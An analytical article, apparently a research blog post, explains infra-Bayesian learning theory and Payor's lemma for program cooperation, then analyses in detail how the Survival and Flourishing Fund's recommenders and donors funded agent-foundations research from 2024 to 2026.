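CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's research group. Through her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to build a theory of agents from learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving how quickly a learner can learn to perform well. A common measure is regret, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it could have gotten by following the best policy from the start. For alignment, she aims to define what it means for a system to have a goal, or to learn someone else's, precisely enough to prove that a particular design would serve its user.

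The obvious starting point is a Bayesian learner with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. This works very well if the true hypothesis is on the list. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a thousand, the learner's total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits.

An agent in the real world can't assume that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. The world contains the agent's own hardware, along with people and machines at least as complicated as the agent, and a complete description of all that would not fit inside the agent. Learning theorists call this the non-realisable case, and a Bayesian learner can fail badly in it.

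Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads 90% of the time, or 10% of the time. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 flips with 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. The learner is almost certain that the coin favours heads. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, expecting to get back 90 cents, and will lose an average of 10 cents a flip. If 55 of the flips had been tails, it would have been just as sure that the coin favours tails.

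Adding a third hypothesis for the fair coin would fix this case, but nobody can add every truth that might turn up. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, changes what counts as a hypothesis. A hypothesis is now a set of probability distributions, C, and the learner judges each policy π by its worst expected result over that set:

V(π) = min over P in C of E_P[U | π],

where U is what the learner wants to maximise. It then picks the policy with the highest V.

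Let C contain every distribution in which the chance of heads on each flip is between 10% and 90%. A ticket on heads is then worth 10 cents in the worst case, and so is a ticket on tails. Picking one of the two at random is worth 50 cents whatever the chance of heads. At a price of 60 cents, the learner buys nothing, which is the right decision for a fair coin.

The change also lets a learner use partial knowledge. Suppose every second flip is heads, and the others follow a rule far too complicated to model. One hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every second flip is heads. It doesn't restrict the other flips, so it can be true even though the learner can't accurately model the whole sequence. A learner that comes to rely on it can buy heads tickets on every second flip and skip the others. The goal is to guarantee that the learner eventually does about as well as the true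 partial hypothesis allows.

If the coin really comes up heads 90% of the time, a learner whose only hypothesis is the wide set above will still be too cautious to buy, and will miss a profit of 30 cents on every flip. A wider set makes this worse. In the extreme case, the set includes worlds where every action leads to disaster, so all policies have the same worst result and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The theory therefore needs sets that are narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to contain the truth, and mathematics alone can't determine which sets suit the real world.

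Kosoy has proved regret bounds for some bandit problems with this sort of uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it doesn't know. The theorems cover learning under a wrong or incomplete model, but the learner has no long-term plans and no model of its user. Finding a worst case over a large set of distributions can also take an enormous amount of computation, and no AI company trains its systems to do it.

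Supporters can fairly reply that any guarantee about a powerful AI system will have to cover the non-realisable case, since a proof that assumes the system's model of the world is correct would be of very little use. That is a good reason to prefer infra-Bayesian theory to ordinary Bayesian theory, but a weaker reason to expect either to describe a trained network. To apply the guarantee in practice, somebody would have to show that a trained network behaves approximately like the ideal learner, or build a different kind of system that does. CORAL received $140,000, the least of the six core recipients and a small sum for the amount of work remaining.

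### Payor's lemma

Payor's best-known result is about programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Programs that can inspect each other can avoid mutual defection. MIRI's work on the problem includes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

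The notation □x means "there is a proof of x". According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove □x → x, then it can prove x. Payor's lemma has a slightly different premise. If the system can prove □(□x → x) → x, then it can prove x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the symbols a helpful reading. Let x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is "trustworthy" if □x → x, meaning that it will cooperate if it can prove that it will. The premise is then that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six steps:

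1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. This follows from step 1 by the standard rules for □.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the premise.
4. □x → x. Steps 2 and 3 together show that the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Step 4 has just been proved, so the group is provably trustworthy.
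6. x. By steps 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

Andrew Critch, SFF's co-founder, applied the lemma to three programs in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the group of three is trustworthy. So if all three find such a proof, all three cooperate. This conditional is the premise of the lemma, which then implies that they do cooperate. Critch counts about six lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in a version that first proves Löb's theorem. Critch, who helped build the S-Process, was therefore familiar with Payor's work. That may have helped, although Critch is not among the 2025 evaluators SFF has named.

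Payor calls this a "small result" and says he wanted a better model of choice. Under Löb's theorem, cooperation is a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He preferred a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it did. For two programs, A and B, the rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

Here A and B also stand for the statements that each program cooperates.

This program makes the same choices as FairBot. If A cooperates, there is a proof of □A → B. That proof can be checked, so there is also a proof that A provably cooperates. Combining the two gives a proof that B cooperates. Conversely, any proof that B cooperates also proves that B cooperates if A provably does, so A cooperates. A therefore cooperates exactly when there is a proof that B does, which is FairBot's rule.

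The argument appears in the comments under Critch's post. *Is there only one FairBot?* likewise describes Payor's condition as an equivalent formula for the earlier program, and a July 2026 post is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". The lemma has not produced new program behavior, at least for programs that rely on ordinary proofs.

Payor's condition may still be a better way to reason about cooperating programs. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) models the problem as a tree of possible worlds, in which each level represents one player imagining the other. Showing that two programs cooperate takes two levels with Payor's condition and four with Löb's theorem. According to the post, two levels is much closer to how people reason about each other, because one person imagines the other imagining them and goes no further.

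The author later conceded in the comments that the approach needs an extra assumption. The program should defect against an opponent that always defects. But by the equivalence above, it will cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and an inconsistent proof system can prove anything, including that false statement. So the result depends on the system being consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

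A reader of Critch's post raised a more practical worry. The statement "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates" is automatically true when no such proof exists. An agent that could prove that no such proof exists would therefore cooperate anyway, which looks self-destructive. The reply was that the agent can never prove this within its own system, again because of Löb's theorem, so this case never arises. The person replying admitted that two oddities might be cancelling each other out. The defence works for the formal model but makes it a less convincing account of why a sensible agent would cooperate.

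### From proofs to probabilities

The main hope for Payor's lemma is that it will still work when agents are uncertain. Real agents seldom prove anything about each other and have to rely on probabilities. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem works poorly with probabilities. Under that theorem, a system that trusts its belief in x must already believe x. This is false for probabilities, since a person can be confident that their estimate of a rare event is accurate without expecting the event to happen. Löb-based cooperation is also fragile, because whether two programs cooperate can depend on which of two trustworthy proof systems each one uses.

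Demski thinks Payor's lemma looks much easier to extend. He had already proved a version for probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, but wasn't satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable. In the later post he tried and failed to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure that works without a prior definition of "cooperate". He wasn't sure he had found the right analogy with the procedure based on Löb's theorem. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the extension to probabilities as a possibility.

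Even a successful extension might not work against a large neural network because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out, proving anything about such an opponent's output may be difficult or impossible. The paper instead studies programs that simulate each other. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it meets a copy of itself, the simulations nest until one of them cooperates outright, and every program above it then does the same. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. This approach requires running the opponent, but not proving anything about it.

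Payor's more recent work can be read as a response to the problem of opacity, though it doesn't make the lemma usable for today's networks. He wants AI systems whose trustworthiness people can check. He says that in 2025 and 2026 he has worked mostly on better foundations for theorem proving and formally verified software, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification requires. He is designing a programming language with dependent types. An ordinary type might specify that a function takes a list and returns a list, while a dependent type can also specify that the returned list has the same elements in sorted order. The computer then checks that the code does this. He hopes language models will write many of the proofs, which people wouldn't have to take on trust because a machine can check them.

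This is useful to safety if it works, but it is some distance from agent foundations. A verified program does what its specification requires, and nobody has a specification for "pursues what people intend". Payor says the language isn't an answer to the whole problem. He also still thinks about agents, knowledge and corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction), so his $202,000 may have paid for work on both the language and these topics. The stated purpose of the 2025 grant was general support of his research, and in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists his project as "Formal Verification Foundations Research". He is therefore an exception to the rule that general support for a core recipient pays for theory about agents.

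### AFFINE

The two AFFINE grants are even harder to interpret. SFF lists $165,000 for "Technical Research" and $79,000 for "Algorithm Design", both for general support, and does not describe the work. AFFINE counts as a core recipient mainly because its full name includes agent foundations. SFF's 2026 list includes another grant for the Technical Research project but none for Algorithm Design, which may have finished, failed to win support or never applied.

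Without AFFINE and Payor, the 2025 total would be $1,221,000, or 3.6% of the round. That is still about twelve times the core total for 2024.

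## Which evaluators chose theory in 2024 and 2025

The core recipients received $1,667,000 in 2025. The Main and Freedom Tracks gave similar amounts, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, the simulated evaluator that follows the panel's average opinion, gave less. The Fairness Track gave nothing. This breakdown is a rough test of whether theorists depended on a single supporter.

The table uses the figures that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2025. It omits the Fairness Track, which gave nothing to any of these recipients.

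| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, Technical Research | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
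| AFFINE, Algorithm Design | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |
| **Core total** | $634,000 | $691,000 | $342,000 | $1,667,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| ACS | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $706,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |
| Topos Institute | $7,000 | $211,000 | $2,000 | $220,000 |
| **Adjacent total** | $116,000 | $2,097,000 | $3,000 | $2,216,000 |
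| **MIRI** | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

Core recipients got 4.2% of the Main Track's money, 4.9% of the Freedom Track's and 9.6% of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's. Six of the seven core grants included money from both human tracks, so at least two Recommenders supported each of them. The adjacent groups relied far more on the Freedom Track, getting 15% of its money but less than 1% of the Main Track's and about 0.1% of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's.

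The Fairness Track gave nothing to the core or adjacent groups in 2024 either. SFF recruits the track's members to support work on fairness, which it defines as a society in which morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances. Mathematical theory has little to do with that, so the zeros are weak evidence of what those Recommenders thought of the mathematics. However, the theory arguably has just as little to do with freedom, and the Freedom Track's members still funded it.

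### Why the average favoured agent foundations

The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave core recipients about twice the share that either human track did. This is surprising because averaging can greatly reduce funding for a group that most evaluators ignore. Eisenstat accounts for much of the money, but even without him, core recipients got 5.4% of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's money, compared with 2.6% of the Main Track's and 3.5% of the Freedom Track's. The Synthetic Mean Recommender funded only 31 of the 88 grants in the announcement, including all seven core grants.

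A likely explanation is that more Recommenders saw some value in these theorists than gave them money. Suppose that near the end of the process, each of the twelve human Recommenders still has a use for the next dollar that they rate at 5. All twelve rate the next dollar to a theorist at 4, so none of them funds the theorist. One Recommender has funded a larger organisation until they rate its next dollar at 5 too, and the other eleven see no value in giving it more. The theorist's average rating is 4 and the organisation's is about 0.4, so the Synthetic Mean Recommender funds the theorist.

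A few enthusiasts can't easily produce this result late in the process, because anyone who rated the theorist's next dollar above 5 would keep funding the theorist themselves until the rating fell to 5. Early on, however, a few very high ratings could raise the average enough to attract some of the simulated evaluator's money. The figures are evidence that support for core recipients was fairly wide, but not proof.

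The same reasoning may explain why the adjacent groups got almost nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Once the Freedom Track had directed $1,002,000 to PIBBSS, even a Recommender who liked the group might have seen little value in giving it more. Or the other nine Recommenders may never have been interested. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, because a zero can mean that a Recommender disliked a project, had a conflict of interest, or thought others had already given it enough.

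The large percentage is also a share of a small budget. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave the core recipients a total of $342,000, less than the $402,000 it gave to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The recommender's money increased the theorists' grants by about a quarter.

SFF lets Recommenders publish their ratings if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. If one Main Track member published their curves for the core recipients, readers would learn more about who supported theory than they can from all the track totals.

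### The people on each panel

Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 agreed to let SFF publish their names, compared with six of twelve in 2024.

| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan and three anonymous members | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two anonymous members |
| Freedom | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and one anonymous member | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and one anonymous member |
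| Fairness | Irene Solaiman and two anonymous members | Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár |

Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Watson stayed on the Freedom Track. The third member may have changed. On the Main Track, none of the people named in 2024 is named in 2025.

In 2025, MIRI, PIBBSS and ACS received three of the Freedom Track's four largest recommendations. The other, for $749,000, went to the RAND Corporation's centre for technology and security policy. The Freedom Track panel contributed to 71 of the 88 grants, while the Main Track, with twice as many members, contributed to 60. A small amount from the Freedom Track is therefore poor evidence of special interest in a project, but the amounts for PIBBSS and ACS are better evidence because they are much larger than what the panel gave most applicants.

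That interest may have come from one member of the Freedom Track, or all three may have contributed equally. The track directed an average of $4.7 million per member, so one member with an average budget could have paid for all of PIBBSS's $1,002,000 and ACS's $689,000 with about $3 million left. The members also may not have chosen these groups for their theory, since PIBBSS runs programmes for researchers, ACS does experiments, and both grants were for general support.

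In 2025, the adjacent groups depended heavily on the Freedom Track. Without its money, they would have had $119,000 between them, or 5% of what they got, while the core recipients would have kept 59% of theirs. The true loss might have been smaller, because some other Recommenders might have given more if the Freedom Track had given less.

### MIRI's grant and conflicts of interest

Soares, MIRI's president, and Bourgon, its chief executive, were Main Track evaluators in 2025. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year. The Main Track supplied $46,000 of this, about 0.3% of that track's money, and the Freedom Track supplied the rest.

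SFF's announcement does not report any recusals. If the conflict rules that Mowshowitz described in 2021 still applied, Soares and Bourgon could not fund MIRI, and the $46,000 must have come from the four other Main Track members. That fits the figures better, because two leaders who were free to fund their own organisation would probably have given it more than 1% of the money that two average Main Track members directed.

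The grant to MIRI can't count as support for agent foundations, but it illustrates the champion rule well. The people who knew MIRI best were probably unable to support it, and most of the others on their track evidently preferred to fund other organizations. One enthusiastic member of a different track would have been enough to get MIRI one of the largest grants of the round.

The Main Track gave Eisenstat $251,000, more than it gave any other core recipient. MIRI, his former employer, was to receive half of the money on his behalf. It is unclear whether a former employee counted as a conflict of interest, and so whether Soares and Bourgon could take part in the decision. If they did, they may have championed him. If they stepped aside, his supporters had no such close connection to MIRI, which would be stronger evidence that the panel as a whole valued his research.

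The core recipients' $634,000 from the Main Track depends partly on the same unknown. Two average Main Track members could have supplied all of it with about 13% of the money they directed, or all six members could have supplied it with an average of 4% each.

### Earlier grants and conditional money

The track figures include money that Speculators had already awarded. The core recipients had $630,000 of this, and the panel added only $1,045,000 in new money. Eisenstat received $573,000 of the new money, more than half. Wentworth received $58,000 on top of his $200,000 Speculation Grant, and Payor received nothing more because his earlier award exceeded his recommendation.

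Speculation Grants covered 37% of the amount recommended for core recipients, but only 7% for the adjacent groups. The Recommenders still had to decide how much each theorist should get in total, and for Wentworth and Lorell they recommended more than the Speculators had given. But the evaluator who helped Wentworth or Payor most may have been a Speculator who was not on the panel.

The adjacent groups' problem was instead that most of their money was in Matching Pledges. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, called the matching programme an experiment to encourage wider fundraising because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". The core recipients ignored the programme, which he said applicants were free to do.

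The table lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's firm and conditional amounts, and the outside donations each recipient needed to claim its full pledge.

| Recipient | Firm | Conditional | Outside money needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core recipients | $1,667,000 | $0 | $0 | None |
| PIBBSS | $20,000 | $994,000 | $994,000 | 30 June 2026 |
| ACS | $400,000 | $306,000 | $204,000 | 31 December 2025 |
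| Timaeus | $70,000 | $206,000 | about $275,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| Topos Institute | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| MIRI | $0 | $1,607,000 | $1,607,000 | 31 December 2025 |

Only $690,000 of the adjacent groups' $2,216,000 was firm. The rest was pledged on the condition that they together raise about $1.5 million. PIBBSS had to raise two-thirds of that, because 98% of its recommendation was a pledge.

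MIRI's figure includes its Speculation Grant as conditional money, as SFF's full table does. According to the announcement, $880,000 of the round's conditional money began as Speculation Grants, which would explain the classification.

At least $2.97 million of the $3.66 million that the Freedom Track directed to MIRI and the adjacent groups was conditional, which makes it harder to tell how much the panel favored them. A pledge boosts an applicant's ratings, so the Recommenders may have been less enthusiastic about PIBBSS than its $1,002,000 suggests. But the boost applied to every Recommender's ratings, and the Main Track still gave PIBBSS only $12,000. Applicants with pledges received 56% of the Freedom Track's money and 40% of the Main Track's. The Freedom Track's members may have preferred applicants that happened to have pledges, or their ratings may have responded more strongly to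 the boost.

The panel's recommendations favour the adjacent groups, and they better reflect the algorithm's estimate of what the money could achieve. The firm amounts favour the core recipients by more than two to one, and they matter more to a researcher who has to plan a salary.

### How 2024 compares

In 2024, the Freedom Track was the only source of core money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published these figures for that round:

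| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | $0 | $103,000 | $0 | $103,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $0 | $0 | $343,000 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $213,000 | $0 | $213,000 |
| ACS | $0 | $12,000 | $52,000 | $64,000 |
| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $142,000 | $16,000 | $38,000 | $197,000 |
| Simplex | $5,000 | $0 | $69,000 | $74,000 |

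Eisenstat relied on a committed supporter among the evaluators much more clearly in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024, at least nine of the twelve Recommenders gave him nothing, as did the evaluator that followed their average. He got his grant because someone on the Freedom Track wanted to fund him. Topos was in the same position. Timaeus, which tests its theory on trained networks, instead got all of its money from the Main Track.

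The Synthetic Mean Recommender supported Simplex and ACS that year. Simplex received 93% of its grant from this simulated evaluator and $5,000 from the only human track that funded it. This looks like the case described above, in which several Recommenders see some value in a group but prefer to spend their own money elsewhere.

Core funding rose by $1,564,000 between 2024 and 2025, with $634,000 of the increase coming from the Main Track, $588,000 from the Freedom Track and $342,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Main Track gave core work none of its money in 2024 and 4.2% in 2025, so the change must reflect new Recommenders, new applicants or a change of mind. All the Recommenders named in 2025 were new to the list, including two leaders of MIRI, and five of the six core recipients had no grant in the earlier round. Either change alone could have produced the increase.

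Theory funding from the Freedom Track increased mainly because members who were already willing to fund theory had more money to direct. They directed $13.99 million in 2025, more than four times the $3.29 million of the year before. If they had kept giving 3.1% of it to core recipients, as they did in 2024, those recipients would have received about $438,000. The larger budget alone would therefore account for more than half of the track's increase. The rest came from a rise in the core recipients' share, to 4.9%.

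### What a larger budget would have added

For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how the same Recommenders would have spent an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. It allocated the first $5 million according to how far Tallinn had said he would defer to each Recommender, and divided the rest in proportion to those judgments. The published list includes only increases of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's original request.

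| Recipient | Actual recommendation | Added with $5 million more | Added with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $70,000 | $260,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Payor | $202,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Timaeus and Topos would have received 4.7% of the extra $15 million, compared with 1.4% of the actual round, so the size of the budget constrained both of them. They were not the top priority for extra money, though. Most of their increase would have come only after the first $5 million, and METR, which evaluates AI models, would have gained $1,210,000.

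The core recipients would have gained much less. None appears to have a listed increase above Payor's $40,000, and Eisenstat has no entry. A year earlier, an extra $10 million would have more than doubled his grant. By 2025, the Recommenders apparently thought he had most of the money he could use well, or at least most of what he had asked for. An increase for him could still be missing from the list if it was below both thresholds.

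This limits what one can conclude from the Synthetic Mean Recommender's generosity. Many Recommenders may have wanted to give a theorist a few tens of thousands of dollars more, but not much beyond that. If they had been eager to expand agent foundations, much of the additional $15 million would have gone to it, unless the requests were small. Even an enthusiastic Recommender can't put much money into a project run by one person. SFF doesn't publish the requests, so one can't tell from the simulation whether the panel lacked enthusiasm or the theorists lacked plans for larger groups.

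### Tallinn's priorities

The notes to *Jaan Tallinn*, an interview on the Manifold podcast, describe Tallinn's published list of priorities as his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. SFF says that its donors' priorities guide the evaluators, who are free to support work outside them and sometimes do. The 2025 results broadly fit Tallinn's aim, since most of the money went to AI. But people who work on agent foundations, test AI models or campaign for a halt to AI development can all claim to reduce the risk of extinction, so the aim doesn't explain why core recipients got 5% of the round instead of 1% or 20%.

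Tallinn's actual giving suggests that theory was a minor interest at most. He reports in his overview that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, more than the $42 million he had committed to give. The evaluators' recommendations for the core and adjacent groups that year come to about 1.4% of the $51 million, or 2.2% with the Initiative Committee's $400,000 for Topos. He may have funded other theory outside SFF, but theory would be a large part of his giving only if he gave it several million dollars more.

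Tallinn influenced the 2025 results more clearly by choosing how far to trust each Recommender. The Freedom Track's share of the money rose from 17% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, while the Fairness Track's fell from 12% to 5%. Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round, and SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct no more than $4 million. If its members had directed $4 million in the same proportions, core recipients would have received about $200,000 instead of $691,000, and the adjacent groups about $600,000 instead of $2,097,000. With less to spend, they would have concentrated on their favourites, so the loss to theory might have been larger or smaller than this. Tallinn hasn't said why he trusted them with so much more money, and their interest in theory may not have been a reason.

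## 2026: a second donor and larger theory grants

The 2026 Main Round had two donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. SFF recommended $1,929,000 for core recipients, more than half of it for Dovetail, a small research group that had received no grants in earlier rounds. Moskovitz appears to have supplied $1,799,000 of that total. Tallinn's share fell from $1,667,000 in 2025 to $130,000.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications, due by 22 April, it named Tallinn as the only Funder. It expected to direct $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million through each of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, for a total of at most $28 million. The final total was $63.64 million, more than twice that upper estimate. Moskovitz accounts for most of the excess, but Tallinn's amounts alone also exceeded the estimate, at about $34.1 million, almost exactly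 what he provided the year before.

### Who paid for what

Seventy of the round's 115 rows name both Tallinn and Moskovitz and list two amounts, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table doesn't say who gave which. Of the Matching Pledges, marked ‡, 17 are in rows that name only Tallinn, and the other 22 are all attached to the first amount in a shared row. The pledges and the first amounts are therefore almost certainly Tallinn's. On this reading, $9.0 million of Tallinn's money had a matching condition, and none of Moskovitz's $29.0 million did.

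Moskovitz probably gave as an individual, since SFF credits him by name rather than Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* distinguishes his personal fortune of about $11 billion from the roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures and further money in donor-advised funds. A gift from Good Ventures would normally carry the foundation's name, but one from a donor-advised fund might carry his, so it is uncertain which account the money came from. Either way, his support is a change from 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding organisations associated with the rationality community. His largest amount in the 2026 round, $3,011,000, was for one of those organisations, Lightcone Infrastructure.

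The table below assumes that the first amount in each row is Tallinn's.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Of which conditional | Moskovitz | 2026 total | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,019,000 | $0 |
| Eisenstat | $65,000 | $0 | $435,000 | $500,000 | $593,000 |
| Payor | $9,000 | $0 | $198,000 | $207,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, Technical Research | $37,000 | $0 | $166,000 | $203,000 | $165,000 |
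| Core recipients and projects absent in 2026 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $707,000 |
| **Core total** | $130,000 | $0 | $1,799,000 | $1,929,000 | $1,667,000 |
| ACS | $958,000 | $228,000 | $622,000 | $1,580,000 | $706,000 |
| Timaeus | $685,000 | $316,000 | $144,000 | $829,000 | $276,000 |
| Topos Institute | $424,000 | $418,000 | $219,000 | $643,000 | $220,000 |
| PIBBSS | $564,000 | $482,000 | $0 | $564,000 | $1,014,000 |
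| **Adjacent total** | $2,631,000 | $1,444,000 | $985,000 | $3,616,000 | $2,216,000 |

Core recipients got 3.0% of the round, down from 4.9%, because the round grew much faster than their grants did. The adjacent groups got 5.7%. As in 2025, none of the core money was conditional. But all except $6,000 of Topos's money from Tallinn depended on Topos raising money elsewhere.

### Preference or accounting?

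Moskovitz and Tallinn gave almost the same amount to core work and the adjacent groups combined, $2,784,000 and $2,761,000 respectively. At face value, they seem to have opposite preferences between the two. Moskovitz put 6.2% of his money into core work and 3.4% into the adjacent groups, while Tallinn put in 0.4% and 7.7% of his.

For three recipients who returned from 2025, Moskovitz's money may have replaced Tallinn's instead of adding to it. Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE's Technical Research project received $960,000 between them in 2025, all from Tallinn. In 2026 they received $910,000, of which Tallinn supplied only $111,000. A researcher working alone can use only so much money, and once one donor has covered the salary, evaluators see little value in adding more from the other. Eisenstat's amounts from the two donors add up to exactly $500,000, which may be the most he asked for or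 the most that any evaluator thought he could use. Dovetail is the only core recipient that clearly brought the field more SFF money than it had the year before.

Tallinn's share of the joint grants ranges from under 2% for Dovetail to over 99% for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy organisation that got $1,079,000 from him and $3,000 from Moskovitz. The donors therefore didn't split every joint grant in proportion to their budgets, which would have made Tallinn's share about 54% each time.

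Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a funding platform that builds on software he helped develop for SFF and uses a more flexible rule. Two donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount they both want it to have. The donor who wants it to have more pays the rest alone. It is unknown whether SFF used a similar rule in 2026. If it used this one, Tallinn's $19,000 would have been his share of roughly the first $35,000 for Dovetail, and Moskovitz alone would have paid the remaining $984,000. Across all four core recipients, the two donors would have shared the cost of only about $241,000 in grants. Even if costs were shared fairly in this way, the figures would imply that Tallinn's side of the process wanted much less for core work than Moskovitz's side did.

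A Funder can send money to Dovetail just by trusting a Recommender who likes it. Suppose Moskovitz's settings let a particular Recommender direct $5 million, while Tallinn's let the same person direct $100,000. If the software charges the donors in that ratio, Moskovitz pays 98% of everything that Recommender funds and Tallinn pays 2%, whatever either man thinks of the recipients.

The table contains a hint of this. Tallinn's share of Dovetail's grant is 1.9%, and his share is between 1.7% and 2.4% in five other rows: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Good Ancestors Policy, Less Death, Modeling Cooperation and Sage Future. These groups have little in common with agent foundations or, judging by their names, with each other. If Moskovitz trusted one or two Recommenders far more than Tallinn did, that would produce a cluster like this. The cluster could also be a coincidence, since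 SFF rounds to the nearest $1,000 and Modeling Cooperation's share is calculated from just $2,000.

Speculation Grants, which come from Tallinn's side, are a less likely explanation for his small amounts. All the Speculation Grants to core recipients in 2024 and 2025 were multiples of $5,000, but only one of Tallinn's four core amounts in 2026 is a multiple of $5,000, the $65,000 for Eisenstat.

It is also odd that Moskovitz is never the only donor listed, while Tallinn is in forty-five rows. Perhaps Moskovitz added money to a list that Tallinn's allocation had already produced. In that case the $19,000 would be roughly what Dovetail would have received from Tallinn's budget without Moskovitz, and the low figure would reflect what Tallinn's evaluators thought. But then it is hard to see why Payor, whose 2025 recommendation was $202,000, would have received only $9,000 from a budget of the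 same size, unless the new panel thought much less of his work. Payor's figure is easier to explain if the two donors' allocations were calculated jointly, so that each donor's money reduced the need for the other's.

The most likely explanation combines these. Some Recommenders wanted to fund agent foundations, Moskovitz's settings gave them most of their money, and Tallinn's money went elsewhere because those Recommenders had already met the need. That makes Moskovitz the main funder of core work in 2026, but it is weak evidence that he has a special interest in it or that Tallinn has lost interest. Knowing both donors' deference settings would mostly settle the question.

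### Who is missing

MIRI has no grant of its own in 2026, probably because it had plenty of money. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, enough to collect SFF's whole Matching Pledge. Moskovitz then gave it $10 million, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and its reserves roughly tripled.

The fundraiser is also some of the best evidence that a Matching Pledge can bring in money that wouldn't otherwise arrive. By Christmas Eve, MIRI had received $514,853, less than a third of what it needed. The other $1,287,584 came in the last week or so, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI describes donors rallying to secure the match. Some of this is the usual rush at the end of the American tax year, but SFF's deadline fell on the same day, so nobody can separate the two effects.

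Moskovitz gave MIRI more than five times what he gave the core recipients through SFF. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and now campaigns for a halt to AI development. In the SFF round, he also funded Palisade Research ($1,360,000) and PauseAI Global ($480,000). His gifts might suggest that he had warmed to MIRI and the people around it, with theory as a small part of that.

It is less clear why John Wentworth, David Lorell and CORAL, who received a total of $628,000 in 2025, got no grants in the 2026 round. Even past recipients had to submit a new application, and the Recommenders change each round, so the three may not have applied, or the new Recommenders may have been less interested in their work. Wentworth and Lorell could also have had money left over.

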